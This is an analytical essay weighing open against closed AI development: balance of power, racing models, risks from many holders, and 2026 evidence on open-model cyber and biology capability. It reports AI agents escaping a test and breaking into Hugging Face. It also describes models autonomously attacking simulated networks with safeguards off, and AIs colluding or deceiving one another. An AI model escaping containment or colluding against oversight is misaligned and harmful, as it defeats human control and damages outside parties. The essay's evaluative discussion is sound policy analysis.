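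Goertzel and Pitt knew that terrorists might copy an open project. They noted that anyone can already find information about many dangerous technologies, and that terrorist groups make little use of it, apparently because their members are rarely good at turning published science into working machines. They admitted that nobody could say how far this lack of skill protects us. It would protect us less if AI did the engineering. Goertzel and Pitt preferred openness by intuition, and thought neither open nor closed development was a panacea.

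In a review of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, Goertzel (2015) attacked what he called "Friendly AI vanguardism", the idea that only a small and exceptionally rational group can be trusted to build a safe AI. Bostrom had suggested that an international project might have to isolate its scientists physically, although he also thought that all of humanity might have a say in its aims. Goertzel quotes Hruy Tsegaye, an Ethiopian writer and educational technology developer, who called this "the highway to tyranny" and argued that whoever had guns and money would control the chosen few.

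Goertzel was also concerned about who gets to build things with AI. In his talk *The biggest A.I. risks*, he complained that a few large companies with close government ties held much of the world's data and AI capacity. He had an office in Addis Ababa with 25 AI developers and 40 or 50 interns, few of whom could hope for a visa and a job at Google or Tencent. Problems that matter in Ethiopia, such as detecting crop disease or assessing loans for people without bank accounts, received little attention. His organisation SingularityNET was supposed to help by connecting many AIs in a network that nobody owns. In *The crusade against the oligopolies*, he compared this to the struggle of the free operating system Linux against corporate software.

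He did not think prohibition was a realistic alternative. He told Big Think that if the United States and China banned AI research, somebody else would continue it, since people everywhere have computers and textbooks. He thought the most anyone could do was steer the research, which was partly why he chose open source.

Goertzel dislikes central control, yet he has also proposed an "AGI Nanny", a system that would watch over humanity and forcibly prevent dangerous technologies from arriving too soon, then give up its power once people understood AGI well enough. Such a system would be unnecessary if decentralisation were enough to keep people safe. He conceded that it would be a kind of police state, though he hoped for a compassionate one. He and Pitt had asked in the 2012 paper how such a system could come to power ethically, but had not answered.

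### What a balance of power requires

Musk, Altman and Goertzel all rely on a balance of power. If one owner tries to dominate everyone else, other owners with AIs about as strong will stop him. This works only if the AIs are similar in capability, obey their owners and belong to people with different interests, and if defence keeps pace with attack.

AIs that run the same public code can still differ in capability. Bostrom noted that if everyone has the same algorithms, the main remaining differences are in computing power and data. Suppose a million people each run one copy of an AI while a company runs two million. The company's few directors would then have twice as many AIs as the million people combined, and those AIs would all be under one command.

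Openness could therefore shift power towards existing governments and rich companies, because they can buy the most computers. Bostrom also described the opposite case, in which computers are plentiful and AGI needs only one more idea. A small group could then add that idea and build AGI first if developers had published everything, whereas if they had kept everything secret, a large organisation would have the best chance of making all the necessary discoveries. He could not say which case was more likely.

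AIs must also stay similarly capable for long enough to restrain one another. On Slate Star Codex, Alexander saw no point in giving everyone an AI if AIs became uncontrollable almost as soon as they became useful. Goertzel and Pitt wanted a society of AGIs that would correct any member that went wrong, but they conceded that this offered no protection against a member whose intelligence suddenly increased far beyond the others'. They hoped that such a member would struggle to take over the other AGIs' computers before those AGIs could respond.

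Having different owners matters because a single owner has little reason to create its own opposition. Bostrom suggested that if having several AIs helps, a single developer might be best placed to create them, since it could make them equally strong. But he pointed out that the developer would lose by giving an AI goals that conflicted with its own. Rival owners already have conflicting goals, though they may still side with one another against the public.

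The AIs also have to obey the people who are supposed to check the owner's power. A company's chatbot does not meet this condition, even if a billion people use it, because the company keeps control of it. The chatbot may be very good for its users in other ways, but it will not help them resist the company. For a balance of power, people need to possess models themselves or be able to choose among truly independent suppliers.

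Finally, a majority of good AIs can restrain a bad one only if defending is not much harder than attacking. Bostrom imagined a harmful microorganism that is cheap to design and prohibitively expensive to guard against. Well-meaning owners could then be a huge majority and still fail to prevent a disaster, and each additional owner would make a disaster more likely.

### One flaw in every copy

Many AIs might also fail together. Bostrom objected that if the AIs are copies or slight modifications of one template, they may all have the same control flaw. Open development makes this more likely, because laboratories that can use the same code have less reason to develop their own.

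Suppose nine equally strong AIs keep one another in check, and people lose control if most of them are flawed. Suppose also that each design has a 10 per cent chance of having a serious flaw, and that flaws in different designs are independent.

| Designs in use | Chance that most of the nine AIs are flawed |
|---|---|
| Nine, one for each AI | 0.09% |
| Three, each used by three AIs | 2.8% |
| One, used by all nine | 10% |

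Nine AIs are no safer than one if they all share a design, because any flaw in the shared program is on every computer. Goertzel and Pitt were somewhat reassured by Bitcoin, a digital currency that works without a central bank as long as most of its network follows the rules, and they noted how hard it would be for one person to take over enough of a large network. But a shared flaw could affect the whole network without anyone taking it over.

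But outsiders who can read a design may remove some of its flaws, as Hibbard argued. If they cut the chance of a flaw in a single open design from 10 to 2 per cent, that design would be slightly safer than three secret ones, though much less safe than nine. The effect of openness depends on how good outsiders are at finding flaws and how many independent designs there would be without it. Secrecy may not produce many, because several companies have built their language models in similar ways without sharing their code, and those models may share flaws.

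### Many AIs need not serve people

Even AIs with different designs could restrain one another without protecting humans. Bostrom compared our position to that of the other hominid species that once lived alongside *Homo sapiens*. Modern humans constantly competed with one another, but this did not help the other species survive. AIs might also find ways to cooperate that are unavailable to us. Goertzel expected that a balanced field of AGIs would have to coordinate, and thought they might fuse into a sort of combined mind, which he called a "mindplex". He welcomed the possibility, but fused AIs would no longer check one another. He guessed that several AGIs would prevent disasters better than one, but called this debatable.

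Things could also go wrong without the AIs conspiring. Bostrom gave the example of the Flash Crash of 2010, when American share prices plunged and recovered within minutes as simple trading programs reacted to one another. More sophisticated AIs could interact in ways that are harder to predict and stop.

The society of AGIs that Goertzel and Pitt wanted would work best if its members could inspect one another's minds. This would be fairly easy for systems that store their knowledge as explicit logical statements, but most researchers doubted that such systems could reach AGI. Language models don't store knowledge that way, so they would have to judge one another largely by behaviour, as people do, and could be similarly deceived.

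Bostrom described how a balance among AIs might work if they had different goals and none was strong enough to seize control, alone or in a coalition. They would compete for customers and investors by offering people good deals, as companies do now. But companies compete peacefully because a state enforces the law. Without such a state, he thought, the situation might be closer to seventeenth-century Europe, with AIs as the strong states and human populations as small principalities hoping to pick the winning side.

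A state that can enforce the law against every AI must be stronger than any AI's owner, and somebody then has to keep the state in check. This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes decentralisation will remove the need to trust a central power. Hibbard's answer was that an informed public in a democracy would restrain the state. That may be the best answer available, but it depends on voters as much as on open code.

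### What openness adds to competition

Alexander doubted that open code was needed to restrain an AI company. He wrote on Slate Star Codex that people once feared Microsoft would use its dominance to take over the Internet, but Apple and Google outcompeted it, and anyone who disliked Windows could use Linux. He also expected governments to break up or regulate a company that became too powerful. The lead in AI rankings has changed often since 2024, and most of that competition has come from closed companies, which partly supports him. But Linux is open source, so his example also partly supports the case for open code.

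The best case for open models in 2026 is that they protect people when competition among the leading companies fails. Three or four companies might all raise their prices or refuse the same customers, or one government might order all of them to cut off its critics. Neither the companies nor the government could take back a model that people had already downloaded. Users could also alter it to suit their needs, as Goertzel's developers in Addis Ababa would want to. Even a fairly good model is useful, because having an alternative limits what any supplier can demand.

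This protection is weakest against somebody with a much stronger AI. Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* (2026), a July post on a computer science blog, gives reasons to expect that problem to grow. It says that the United States is falling behind in open-weights AI while closed models face more restrictions, and that both trends are bad for a decentralised future. Computers became smaller and more widespread after the 1970s, but AI systems are growing and moving into ever larger data centres. Amodei has described AGI as "a country of geniuses in a data center", and the post asks whether its ruler would be the company that owns the data centre or the AI itself. A person running last year's model on a laptop would have some independence from such a system but little influence over it.

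## Is spreading powerful AI more dangerous than concentrating it?

An AI that is too weak to keep a giant company in check may still be strong enough to do a lot of damage. Soon after OpenAI announced its plan to share its work with everyone, Scott Alexander argued that this danger outweighed anything that sharing AI openly could do for freedom.

### A bomb in every household

Alexander began his essay on Slate Star Codex with H. G. Wells, whose 1914 novel *The World Set Free* described atomic bombs that a man could carry in a handbag. Wells expected these weapons to frighten humanity into forming a world government. Alexander imagined a different history, in which far-sighted elites in 1920 worry that the first country with the bomb will rule the world. They start their own research project and learn that the bomb needs uranium, which is rare enough for one country to control the supply.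 So they invent a bomb that needs no uranium and that anyone can build from the parts of a Model T engine, but a small mistake in assembly will blow up the whole hemisphere. The elites declare victory and send instructions to every household, and both hemispheres are destroyed within a week.

In Alexander's fable, the elites prevent an atomic monopoly but overlook the danger of the bomb itself. The disaster happens because he made the bomb something anyone can build and one careless person can use to destroy everyone. His case against open AI depends on whether AI has these two features too, which the fable can't show.

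Alexander argued that spreading powerful AI might be more dangerous than concentrating it, using the example of a race between two developers. Dr. Good understands that a badly designed AI could destroy humanity, and he will test his own for as long as it takes. Dr. Amoral just wants to finish first, and he wins any fair race because he skips years of testing. Alexander had hoped the race would be unfair, with the best researchers all joining Dr. Good. But if Dr. Good publishes the basic principles of AI while he is still testing, Dr. Amoral can download the plans and run them on his supercomputer that afternoon, and the pace of AI would then depend on "the most careless person in the world".

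This argument depends on both a fast takeoff and a hard control problem. If control is easy, Dr. Amoral gets a faulty product and repairs it. If takeoff is slow, other people have time to notice what he has done and can use their own AIs to respond. Alexander accepted that openness would do some good if progress was slow and control was easy, but he didn't think we could count on that.

He based his case for a fast takeoff mainly on evidence from evolution. It took twenty million years to get from cows with horns to hominids with spears, but only a few tens of thousands to get from spears to nuclear weapons. He inferred that nearly all the differences in intelligence that matter in practice lie within a tiny range. Once researchers had a machine as clever as a cow, he argued, they might reach human level by simulating more neurons, and superintelligence by simulating ten times as many as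 that.

The second half of that comparison is weak evidence, because human brains changed little between spears and nuclear weapons. People's shared stock of knowledge grew instead, which fits Hanson's view of progress better than Alexander's. AI has also spent several years at levels where people could use it and study its failures. A sudden jump could still come later, but it would start from a much better understood machine than Alexander's cow.

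### Is Dr. Good really good?

Hibbard replied in March 2016, using his reasons for expecting a slow takeoff to answer the Dr. Amoral scenario. An AI that needs huge computing resources and has to learn from the outside world, he argued, will be hard to hide. Governments could use AI to help find it and then shut it down, as long as the public insisted on it. Published plans would be of little use to Dr. Amoral if he had nowhere to run the AI unobserved.

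That would protect us only while powerful AI needs large facilities. A program that needs a data centre when it first appears may run on much cheaper equipment years later. Dr. Amoral may also have no reason to hide. He might run a respected company or government laboratory, with every permit he needs, and simply be in a hurry.

Hibbard also asked how anyone would know that Dr. Good was good. Alexander had defined Dr. Good by his caution, but a cautious developer could spend ten years testing an AI that obeyed him and then use it to take over the country. Alexander trusted governments to restrain such people, joking that nobody could accuse the United States of failing to pass complicated regulations. Hibbard answered that a subject as complex as AI is ideal for regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the officials meant to supervise it.

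Hibbard pointed to the Volkswagen scandal, in which the company lied about what its emissions software did and trade secrecy protected the lie. He wanted people to be as angry about large secret AI projects as Volkswagen's customers were about their cars, so that the best developers would refuse to work on such projects and the Dr. Goods would have a reason to actually be good. He did not object to the Dr. Goods becoming rich and famous.

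The Volkswagen case is a good argument for letting outsiders see how an AI works. But an inspector could have caught the company by reading its code in confidence. Alexander objected to giving the design to people who would run it. Hibbard's open-source proposal would let outsiders both inspect the design and run it, so he could be right about Dr. Good and Alexander right about Dr. Amoral.

### Losing the option to wait

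In 2017, Bostrom made a related argument that openness could cause problems even for fairly responsible developers. Suppose that an AI's control system takes six months to design, install and test after the rest of the AI works. A developer with a year's lead can do this and still be first, but one with a month's lead would have to let somebody else go ahead, possibly somebody who skips the work. Openness shortens leads by giving everyone the same algorithms. It also puts more developers near the front, which makes it more likely that at least one will proceed without safeguards and harder for all of them to agree to wait.

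Safety might also reduce performance. If a safe AI runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one, a developer who is far ahead could use the slow version until somebody found a better method or countries agreed to keep unsafe AI out of use. In a close race, a developer who chose it would fall behind almost at once.

The leading companies got into a close race without sharing their code. Their median lead of about seven weeks is roughly a quarter of the six months in Bostrom's example. Openness would therefore add less to the competition at the front than he feared, although it would bring in more developers just behind. A leading company also seems able to delay a release briefly without falling behind, as OpenAI did in the weeks between shelving GPT-6.1 Astra and releasing its successor, but a six-month delay would be a much harder test.

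Bostrom thought openness would do less harm in the early years, since anything published then would probably spread anyway before the final stage. A project could therefore publish its early work and become secretive later. But he saw that this would weaken the case for openness, because a company that can stop sharing whenever it likes has not really promised to share the most powerful AI. A promise that held would also give developers less reason to cut corners to win, because they would expect a fair share of the benefits even if they lost.

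### How much safety would racers give up?

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, had already put much of this reasoning into a small mathematical model. Each of n teams has a capability, c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. Each team also chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI succeeds with probability s and is otherwise a disaster.

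A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. If e is 0, the teams don't mind who wins, and if e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The maximum capability, μ, determines how much skill matters compared with taking risks. When μ is small, the teams have nearly the same ability, so a team can overtake the others by dropping a few precautions. When μ is large, a weak team gains very little by being reckless.

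In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Suppose every team has chosen the same safety level, s, and one considers cutting its own by a tiny amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by about ε/μ. Winning is worth s × e more than losing, so the expected gain is εse/μ. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that case the cut makes a disaster more likely by ε, an expected loss of ε/n. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss, which happens at s = μ/(en), or at complete safety (s = 1) if μ/(en) is greater than 1.

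With five teams, a μ of 2 and an enmity of 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60 per cent. Armstrong and colleagues also solved two cases in which the teams know more. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when μ is 2:

| What each team knows | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
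| Only its own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

More teams and more enmity both make disaster more likely here. Less obviously, so does more information, because it can give a team that learns it is weak reason to gamble and a leader reason to hurry if a rival is close behind.

The case where everyone knows everything shows how openness might reduce safety. The winner's safety level is then its lead over the second team divided by the enmity, e, up to a maximum of 1. With an enmity of 1, a leader who is ahead by 0.5 chooses a safety level of 0.5. If published research cuts that lead to 0.1, the leader's safety level falls to 0.1.

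But openness could also lower the risk. Armstrong and colleagues suggested sharing technologies and discoveries to reduce enmity, and in their model, halving the enmity among five uninformed teams cuts the risk from 60 to 20 per cent. Adding teams can also reduce the risk. If μ is 4, e is 0.5 and each team knows only its own capability, the risk is 4.7 per cent with two teams and 4.0 per cent with five. Only weak teams take risks in this case, and the winner of a larger field is less likely to be weak.

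The percentages aren't forecasts, since nobody knows the value of μ or e for real laboratories. The model also leaves out governments, and each team chooses its precautions only once. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that the model gives every team a payoff of zero after a disaster, which implies that disasters hurt all of them equally. A company that expected its own AI to ruin it and spare its competitors would have a stronger reason to be careful.

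In a later model, *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the fear of coming second can lead players to race however large the shared disaster would be. This fear can cancel out the usual effect, which is that waiting becomes more attractive as mistakes become more harmful. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the assumption that racing benefits the country that does it. It argues that a country that races gives up some safety for speed and makes its opponents more likely to race, so racing isn't in its own interest. Both papers could be right, because governments that overestimate the prize would race as the model predicts, even though racing would be a mistake.

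### Without a singleton

Bostrom thought that openness would also make it less likely that a small group captures the future, which he considered attractive. But it would make a singleton of any kind less likely, including one in which billions of people had a say, and he thought that effect might be catastrophic.

His main reason was that a harmful microorganism could be cheap to design and very hard to guard against, and that hacking, drones or some field nobody has thought of yet might pose the same problem. He thought a world of many independent powers would sooner or later suffer a disaster that hardly any of them wanted, whereas a single coordinated authority might be able to prevent it.

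He also worried about digital minds, meaning conscious beings that exist as software. A company that owned some could keep copying them until the last copy earned just enough to pay for its own electricity and hardware. The result might be a vast population living at bare subsistence. A country that passed laws to protect these minds would probably lose the business to one that didn't, because software can move abroad much more easily than people.

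Bostrom tentatively judged that a closer race would be bad on balance, for both politics and control, if the aim is to reduce the risk of human extinction and other permanent disasters. He allowed in a note that people who care mainly about those alive today might reasonably disagree. A close race makes it more likely that everyone will get some share of the benefits, which he thought mattered more than the size of each share.

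His political conclusion depends heavily on what kind of singleton we would get. He thought a few early owners would find it easier to coordinate than many would. That is plausible, but they would also find it easier to coordinate against everyone else. He did not estimate how often a world order that began with a few owners would turn out to be decent. A reader who expects tyranny to be the usual result could accept all his points about coordination and still prefer the closer race.

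Bostrom wanted developers to share safety techniques, and he generally welcomed openness about a project's goals and how it is run. He thought outsiders might be especially useful for safety, because developers can fool themselves more easily about whether their AI is safe than about whether it works. This openness would provide much of the oversight Hibbard wanted. Bostrom was more doubtful about publishing what an AI can do, partly because *Racing to the Precipice* found that information makes racers less careful.

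### One owner or a hundred?

The risk of disaster can rise sharply with the number of holders of powerful AI. Suppose each holder has a 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster, independently of the others. The chance that none of n holders causes one is 0.99ⁿ, so the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. That is about 5 per cent for five holders and 63 per cent for a hundred.

If a single owner has a 20 per cent chance of using a monopoly to seize power, spreading the AI becomes the riskier choice at about 22 holders, counting only the chance that something goes badly wrong. If the monopolist's chance of abuse is 50 per cent, that happens at 69 holders. On these numbers, going from one company to five looks sensible, but giving the AI to the whole public looks reckless.

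But this comparison treats all disasters as equally bad and assumes nobody can stop them. To include these factors, we can again value a good future at 100 points, extinction at 0 and permanent rule by the AI's owner at 50. The single owner has a 20 per cent chance of seizing power and the same 1 per cent chance as anyone else of causing a disaster.

| Assumption about disasters | Expected loss with 100 holders | Expected loss with one holder |
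|---|---|---|
| Each one is extinction, and they are independent | 63 | 11 |
| The same, but the other holders stop 90% of them | 9.5 | 11 |
| Each one is extinction, but all the holders cause one or none does | 1 | 11 |
| Each one costs 1 point, and they are independent | 1 | 10 |

In the first row, concentrating the AI is much safer. In the second, spreading it among a hundred holders is slightly safer, because they can defend against one another, whereas nobody can stop a single owner. The third row describes a flaw that every copy shares. Shared flaws were a problem for the nine AIs that were supposed to restrain one another, because most of them could fail together. Here a single failure is enough to end the world, so it is safer for the copies to fail together than at a hundred separate times.

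The severity of a disaster may matter most. In the last row, a hundred holders cause one disaster on average, and the world loses one point but survives. Alexander's bomb belongs in the first row, while a hacked hospital or a stolen bank balance belongs in the last. The two kinds of disaster call for opposite policies, although people often describe both as "misuse".

The risk of having many holders grows over time. If each holder's 1 per cent risk of causing extinction is yearly, just five holders have about a 50 per cent chance of causing it within fourteen years. Bostrom makes this point about a world without a singleton. To contain the risk, defences would have to keep improving or somebody would have to reduce the number of holders, and a monopoly would look tempting again.

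### How far behind are open models?

The best current evidence on the gap between open and closed AI comes from tests of hacking ability. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published its first comparison in July 2026. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that the best open-weights models performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

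The four-month figure comes from 70 short tasks that each test a particular skill. The seven-month figure comes from simulated company networks, where a model has to carry out a long attack by itself. Open models were also much cheaper. The Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well across the short tasks as Anthropic's Opus 4.5, but on those that both could solve reliably, it cost $0.28 per task, against $12.50 for Opus 4.5. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused, but the testers only had to ask again.

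It isn't clear that the gap is still closing. AISI warned that its result doesn't show whether open models will match the large improvements that closed ones made in April 2026. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports a different measure, from Epoch AI, on which the newer open model GLM-5.3 scored as well as closed models had six to seven months earlier.

A few months can make a large difference to what a model can do. Just before the Chinese company Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3, the British institute and its American counterpart jointly tested the model on a simulated corporate network (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). Kimi K3 completed 17 of the attack's 32 steps on average, against 28.5 for the best American models, and finished the whole attack once in ten attempts. In another test, the best models used about half of 41 flaws in a web browser's software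 to run code of their choice, and Kimi K3 did so with none. Its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The testers concluded that it could attack a small, poorly defended business network by itself once somebody had given it a way in.

Closed models have since gone much further. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a December test on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with good defences and no planted weaknesses. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took control of it in every completed run, and a typical run by the newer model cost $168. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, the network had no human defenders, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than the testers intended.

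In The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), AISI calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling". If open models keep trailing by about half a year, anyone will be able to download a comparable model in 2027 and remove its safeguards. Since nobody can reverse such a release, it makes sense to delay it while the model's dangers are unclear.

There are already signs of harm from AI-assisted hacking. The Jakarta Post mentions recent attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, describes a "Black October" of critical software vulnerabilities, though he sees the strain on emergency responders as a sign that the system was working. Neither account shows that open models were responsible. A surge in disclosures is also partly good news, because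 people can't fix a flaw until someone finds it.

### Can a chatbot teach someone to make a virus?

Biology could produce far worse disasters than hacking, but there is less evidence about it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether AI helps beginners with laboratory work. In the trial, 153 people with little or no experience spent eight weeks in a laboratory working on harmless versions of tasks involved in making a virus from a known genetic sequence. About half could use the internet and leading AI models without their usual safety filters, while the others had only the internet.

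Four of the 77 people with AI completed the main tasks (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The difference could easily be due to chance (P = 0.759). A larger share of people with AI succeeded at growing cells (69 per cent, compared with 55 per cent), and they tended to get further through the other procedures before failing. The researchers afterwards combined all the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube more useful than any single AI model.

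The result fits Goertzel and Pitt's belief that a lack of practical skill protects us from people who read dangerous science. But the main result can't rule out a fairly large effect, because so few people finished. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the main tasks, a trial this size would have had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting it. The real task would also be harder than the trial, because participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory.

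The trial's most important limitation is that it ended in August 2025, and Hong and colleagues warn against using it to estimate the worst that the most advanced AI could do. It also tested novices, so it provides little evidence about what a trained biologist with bad intentions could do. The trial is decent evidence that releasing the models of mid-2025 did not enable ordinary beginners to produce a virus, but weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

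### Choosing who gets the dangerous version

Developers of closed models have tried options between releasing everything and releasing nothing. Axios reported in September 2026 that OpenAI would limit the full cyber capabilities of GPT-6 Astra to a small group of testers, while the public got a version with more safeguards. This keeps the number of holders in the calculation small and lets the company pick people who are less likely to cause a disaster. The company can also watch for abuse. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Anthropic found people using Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons, then banned and reported the accounts. Nobody could have found and banned these users that way if the users had been running an open model on their own computers.

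But restrictions also block honest users. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face's staff needed to analyse the attack, but the advanced closed models they tried refused to help because the work looked like hacking, so they used open models. In Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?*, the technology executive Philip Rathle cites the case as evidence that open models matter for defence. More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, made a similar argument in a July letter against banning open weights, though some of them stand to profit if open models spread.

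The Hugging Face case complicates both sides' arguments. An open model helped the victim, but the attack came from a closed model controlled by a leading developer that had every reason to prevent it. Restricting the strongest AI to a few developers did not stop it from harming outsiders. But Hugging Face was lucky that weaker models were good enough for the job, and they might not be against an attacker that can defeat Zero Energy.

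A company that chooses who may use the best hacking tools gains some power over everyone it leaves out. It can favour its partners or its own government, and it can use the tools itself. AISI sees the months before open models catch up as time for defenders to prepare, if they have access to the best closed models. During those months, only the company and its chosen users can mount the most advanced attacks. A longer gap would give this small group more time to break into systems, as well as giving defenders more time to repair them.

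## Can power be spread when the best AI costs so much?

A company that published its strongest AI could no longer choose who uses it, but would still own the computers it runs the AI on. Someone running the same model on a few rented machines would get far less from it. Alexander objected that spreading AI would be dangerous, whereas this objection is that it would not spread much power.

### What a download includes

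An open-weights release gives people a working model. They can host it privately, without sending data back to the developer, and adapt it to their own needs. AISI points out that they pay only for the computing. A newspaper that ran its own copy would keep it even if the developer went bankrupt or came to dislike the newspaper's reporting.

Releasing a model does not give people the computers to run it. @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, a Japanese article about an analysis by the research firm RedMonk, mentions an Alibaba model with 2.4 trillion parameters. At half a byte each, these would fill 1.2 terabytes, and a laptop with 32 gigabytes of memory could hold less than 3 per cent of them. Most people who want to use such a model have to rent space on somebody else's computers. They can then use the model but do not possess a copy, although they can move to another host if the first one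 treats them badly.

Developers often withhold the training data too. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) describes a long-running dispute about whether an AI system can count as open source without that data. People who have only the weights can adjust the model, but they can't see what it learned from or repeat the training. Building its successor would take data, skilled researchers and far more computing power than running the model does.

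Being able to download a model doesn't bring customers either. Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle* cites a Mozilla report which found that 73 per cent of large enterprises had adopted closed AI and 57 per cent used open models, so many evidently use both. A company that runs an open model itself becomes responsible for the servers, security, updates and legal compliance. Many would rather pay someone else to do this, and their payments help to fund the next closed model.

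### A hundred copies or a million

Suppose two owners have the same model, but the first has the hardware to run 100 copies at once and the second can run 1,000,000. If each copy uses a kilowatt, including cooling, the first owner needs about as much power as a supermarket, and the second needs the output of a big nuclear reactor.

| Task | Owner with 100 copies | Owner with 1,000,000 copies |
|---|---|---|
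| Answer one question | Same answer, same time | Same answer, same time |
| Finish work that would take one copy a million days, if the copies can divide it evenly | 27 years | 1 day |
| Find a solution when each copy makes one attempt, with a 1 in 100,000 chance of success | 0.1% chance | 99.995% chance |
| Train a successor that would occupy all the larger owner's hardware for three months | 2,500 years | 3 months |

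A tenant who wants advice about a lease needs only one copy of an AI, so an owner with few copies can help just as well as an owner with many. But searching for a new drug or a flaw in a rival's software may take a huge number of attempts. In those cases, almost certainly only the owner with many copies will find the answer, even though both owners' AIs are equally clever.

Training the successor matters most in the long run, because after three months the larger owner has a better model. The two owners continue to have the same AI only if the larger one publishes each new model.

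The advantage is much smaller when much of the work can't be divided among copies. If only half of a job can be divided, 100 copies finish it 1.98 times as fast as one copy, and a million copies finish it only about twice as fast. An experiment on growing crops takes a season however many copies are running. The value of a huge stock of hardware therefore depends on how much of the work that brings power can be divided among copies, as a search for flaws can.

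*Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI* (2024) argues that open release would preserve the balance of power if AGI did what its users wanted, because regulators could use it to keep companies in check and consumers could use it to protect their own interests. This seems right for a consumer who wants to find an unfair clause in a contract. It may also be right for a regulator who checks finished work, because checking a proof or a tax return usually takes less effort than producing it. But if a regulator runs 100 copies of the AGI and wants to follow everything a company's million copies do, each of the regulator's copies has to watch 10,000 of the company's.

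### Hardware or one last idea?

Bostrom didn't think it was clearly bad that openness would favour whoever can buy the most computers. Anyone with money can buy computing power, and he thought a single company or small group was more likely to make a crucial discovery than to acquire most of the world's computers. He concluded that people might reasonably want the outcome to depend on hardware if they would rather have existing governments, elites and ordinary people share influence in proportion to their present wealth and power than have one lucky laboratory hold all of it.

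That would spread power very unequally, since a billionaire would get a large share and a subsistence farmer almost none. It also relies on computing power being "fairly widely distributed", as Bostrom put it. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) describe a much more concentrated supply, with a few companies dominating key steps in making AI chips. They also point out that chips are far easier to withhold than data, algorithms or trained models. They see this mainly as an opportunity for regulation, but it also means that a government or supplier could leave people with a model and no chips to run it on.

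In Bostrom's opposite case, where AGI needs only one more idea, openness helps small groups by making size matter less. A group's chance of finding the last idea is roughly proportional to its size if everything else is public, but if everything is secret, the group has to make all the discoveries itself, and its chance rises faster than its size.

Suppose a company has 900 researchers and ten small groups have 10 each. If all research is public, the small groups together have a 10 per cent chance of being first to find the last idea needed for AGI. If secrecy makes each group's chance proportional to the square of its size, their combined chance falls to about 0.12 per cent. Openness therefore makes a small group about eighty times as likely to win. People who want to spread power may not welcome this, because a group of ten with the only AGI would be a smaller elite than any government.

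Hibbard called for open-source AI but still expected a few large AIs to dominate. He wanted openness so that the public could see what the AIs' owners were doing.

In *Keep the Future Human*, an essay against building AGI at all, Aguirre (2025) expected AI to concentrate power in a handful of giant companies. This can happen even when the software is free. Anyone can download Linux, and the largest cloud companies run it on most of their servers. They became powerful without owning it, by charging customers for data centres and services. But Linux also made it much cheaper to start a technology company, and open models could do the same.

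### How much hardware do followers need?

Some developers have come close to the leaders with much less hardware, so hardware does not decide everything. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train Grok 4, which came out in July 2025. Moonshot used about 5.8 × 10²⁴, or 86 times less, to train the open model Kimi K2.5, released the following January. Kimi K2.5 still scored slightly higher on Epoch AI's index (148.2, against 147.4). It also came within two points of GPT-5, which took about 11 times as much computing to train as Kimi K2.5.

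Epoch AI calls its estimates for the two American models speculative, so these ratios could be badly wrong. Still, they suggest that half a year of improvements in methods can make up for a large shortage of hardware.

However, following is usually cheaper than leading. Followers know which methods have worked, and they can train their models on the answers of a leader's model, which is called distillation. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* says many people believe Chinese laboratories have advanced largely through distillation, though several of the laboratories deny it. To the extent that they have, the leaders have paid for part of their rivals' training. A small developer could then stay close behind a rich one for years without being able to overtake it.

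A shortage of chips may also be holding followers back. The same article, citing Reuters, says Zhipu AI, which makes the open GLM models, allegedly postponed releases because it had less access to advanced chips. The United States had tightened its rules on Asian data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies. If the report is accurate, it supports Bostrom's argument about hardware, because Zhipu could read the published research but lacked the machines to use it.

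The difference in money is also large. Aguirre put annual investment in advancing AI at hundreds of billions of dollars by early 2025. @IT mentions a Chinese state fund of about $8 billion as part of China's support for Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai, the main developers of open models. These companies have other sources of money, and Alibaba is itself rich, but the fund alone would not buy many of the largest data centres.

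### Three months behind, or nine?

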